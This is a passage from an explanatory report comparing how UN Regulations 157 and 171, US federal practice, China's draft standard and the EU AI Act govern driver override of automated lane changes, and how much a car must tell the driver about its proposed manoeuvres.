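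A car approved under Regulation 157 can therefore block a driver who steers into the path of the faster car, which makes sense if the driver has just looked up from a magazine. It could also block a driver who swerves to avoid a ladder if the sensors wrongly detect a vehicle in the left lane. Regulation 171 gives the driver priority in both situations.

The 01 series of Regulation 157 allows automated lane changes, and a later supplement restricts them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the car may make regular lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Heavy buses and lorries may change lanes only where the target lane has a speed limit for every type of vehicle.

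In June 2026, the UN forum also adopted broader rules for self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. The governments also adopted 92 amendments to adapt existing regulations to these vehicles.

### The United States, China and the EU

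In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without advance approval of the design. A maker can therefore introduce lane changes that need no driver confirmation years before a UN rule permits them. Mueller and colleagues call partial automation an "unregulated technology" that makers brought to market rapidly. Under this system, the evidence that an override is poorly designed comes from crashes. NHTSA requires makers to report certain crashes and can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, as it did with Autopilot.

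China is writing its own mandatory standard for what it calls combined driver assistance, and published a draft in September 2025. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that China was watching Regulation 171 closely while developing the standard. The standard may still differ from the regulation. In May, the working party discussed extending some functions to "highway-like" roads, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier between opposing traffic and no crossings. China objected that this category does not fit its classification of roads.

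Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also sets a general rule on human oversight. A high-risk AI system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it. A planner that ranks manoeuvres for a driver would seem an obvious case for this rule.

However, Article 14 applies to cars only indirectly. The Act lists product approval laws and exempts the products they cover from most of its requirements. One of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for approving vehicles. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under that regulation for AI used as a safety component, it has to take Article 14 into account, and carmakers have to satisfy those rules.

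### Reasons and alternatives

Regulation 171 allows a car to propose a manoeuvre only if there is a "justifiable reason" for it, but does not require the car to show the driver that reason. The car must display the proposed manoeuvre, and its signals should help the driver understand what it is about to do. It could meet these requirements by showing an arrow into the left lane, without indicating that a lorry is the reason for the manoeuvre.

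Under Regulation 171, the car must also tell the driver when it suppresses a lane change, using a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Vanholme's planner displayed the reason as well, but under the regulation a driver behind the lorry may learn only that the car will not pull out.

The regulation does not require a proposal to include alternatives, a ranking or a confidence level. A car can propose overtaking without showing that following scored almost as well. An approved car could therefore hide from the driver most of the kind of information that HAVEit's planner had about the choice.

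The monitoring rules would also limit a maker who wanted to show more. They count time spent looking at the dashboard or instrument panel as time looking away. A driver who spent more than five seconds there comparing "overtake" with "follow" would get a warning to look at the road, and the car could not start either manoeuvre until the driver did. The maker would have to keep the comparison very short, have the car speak it or project it onto the windscreen.
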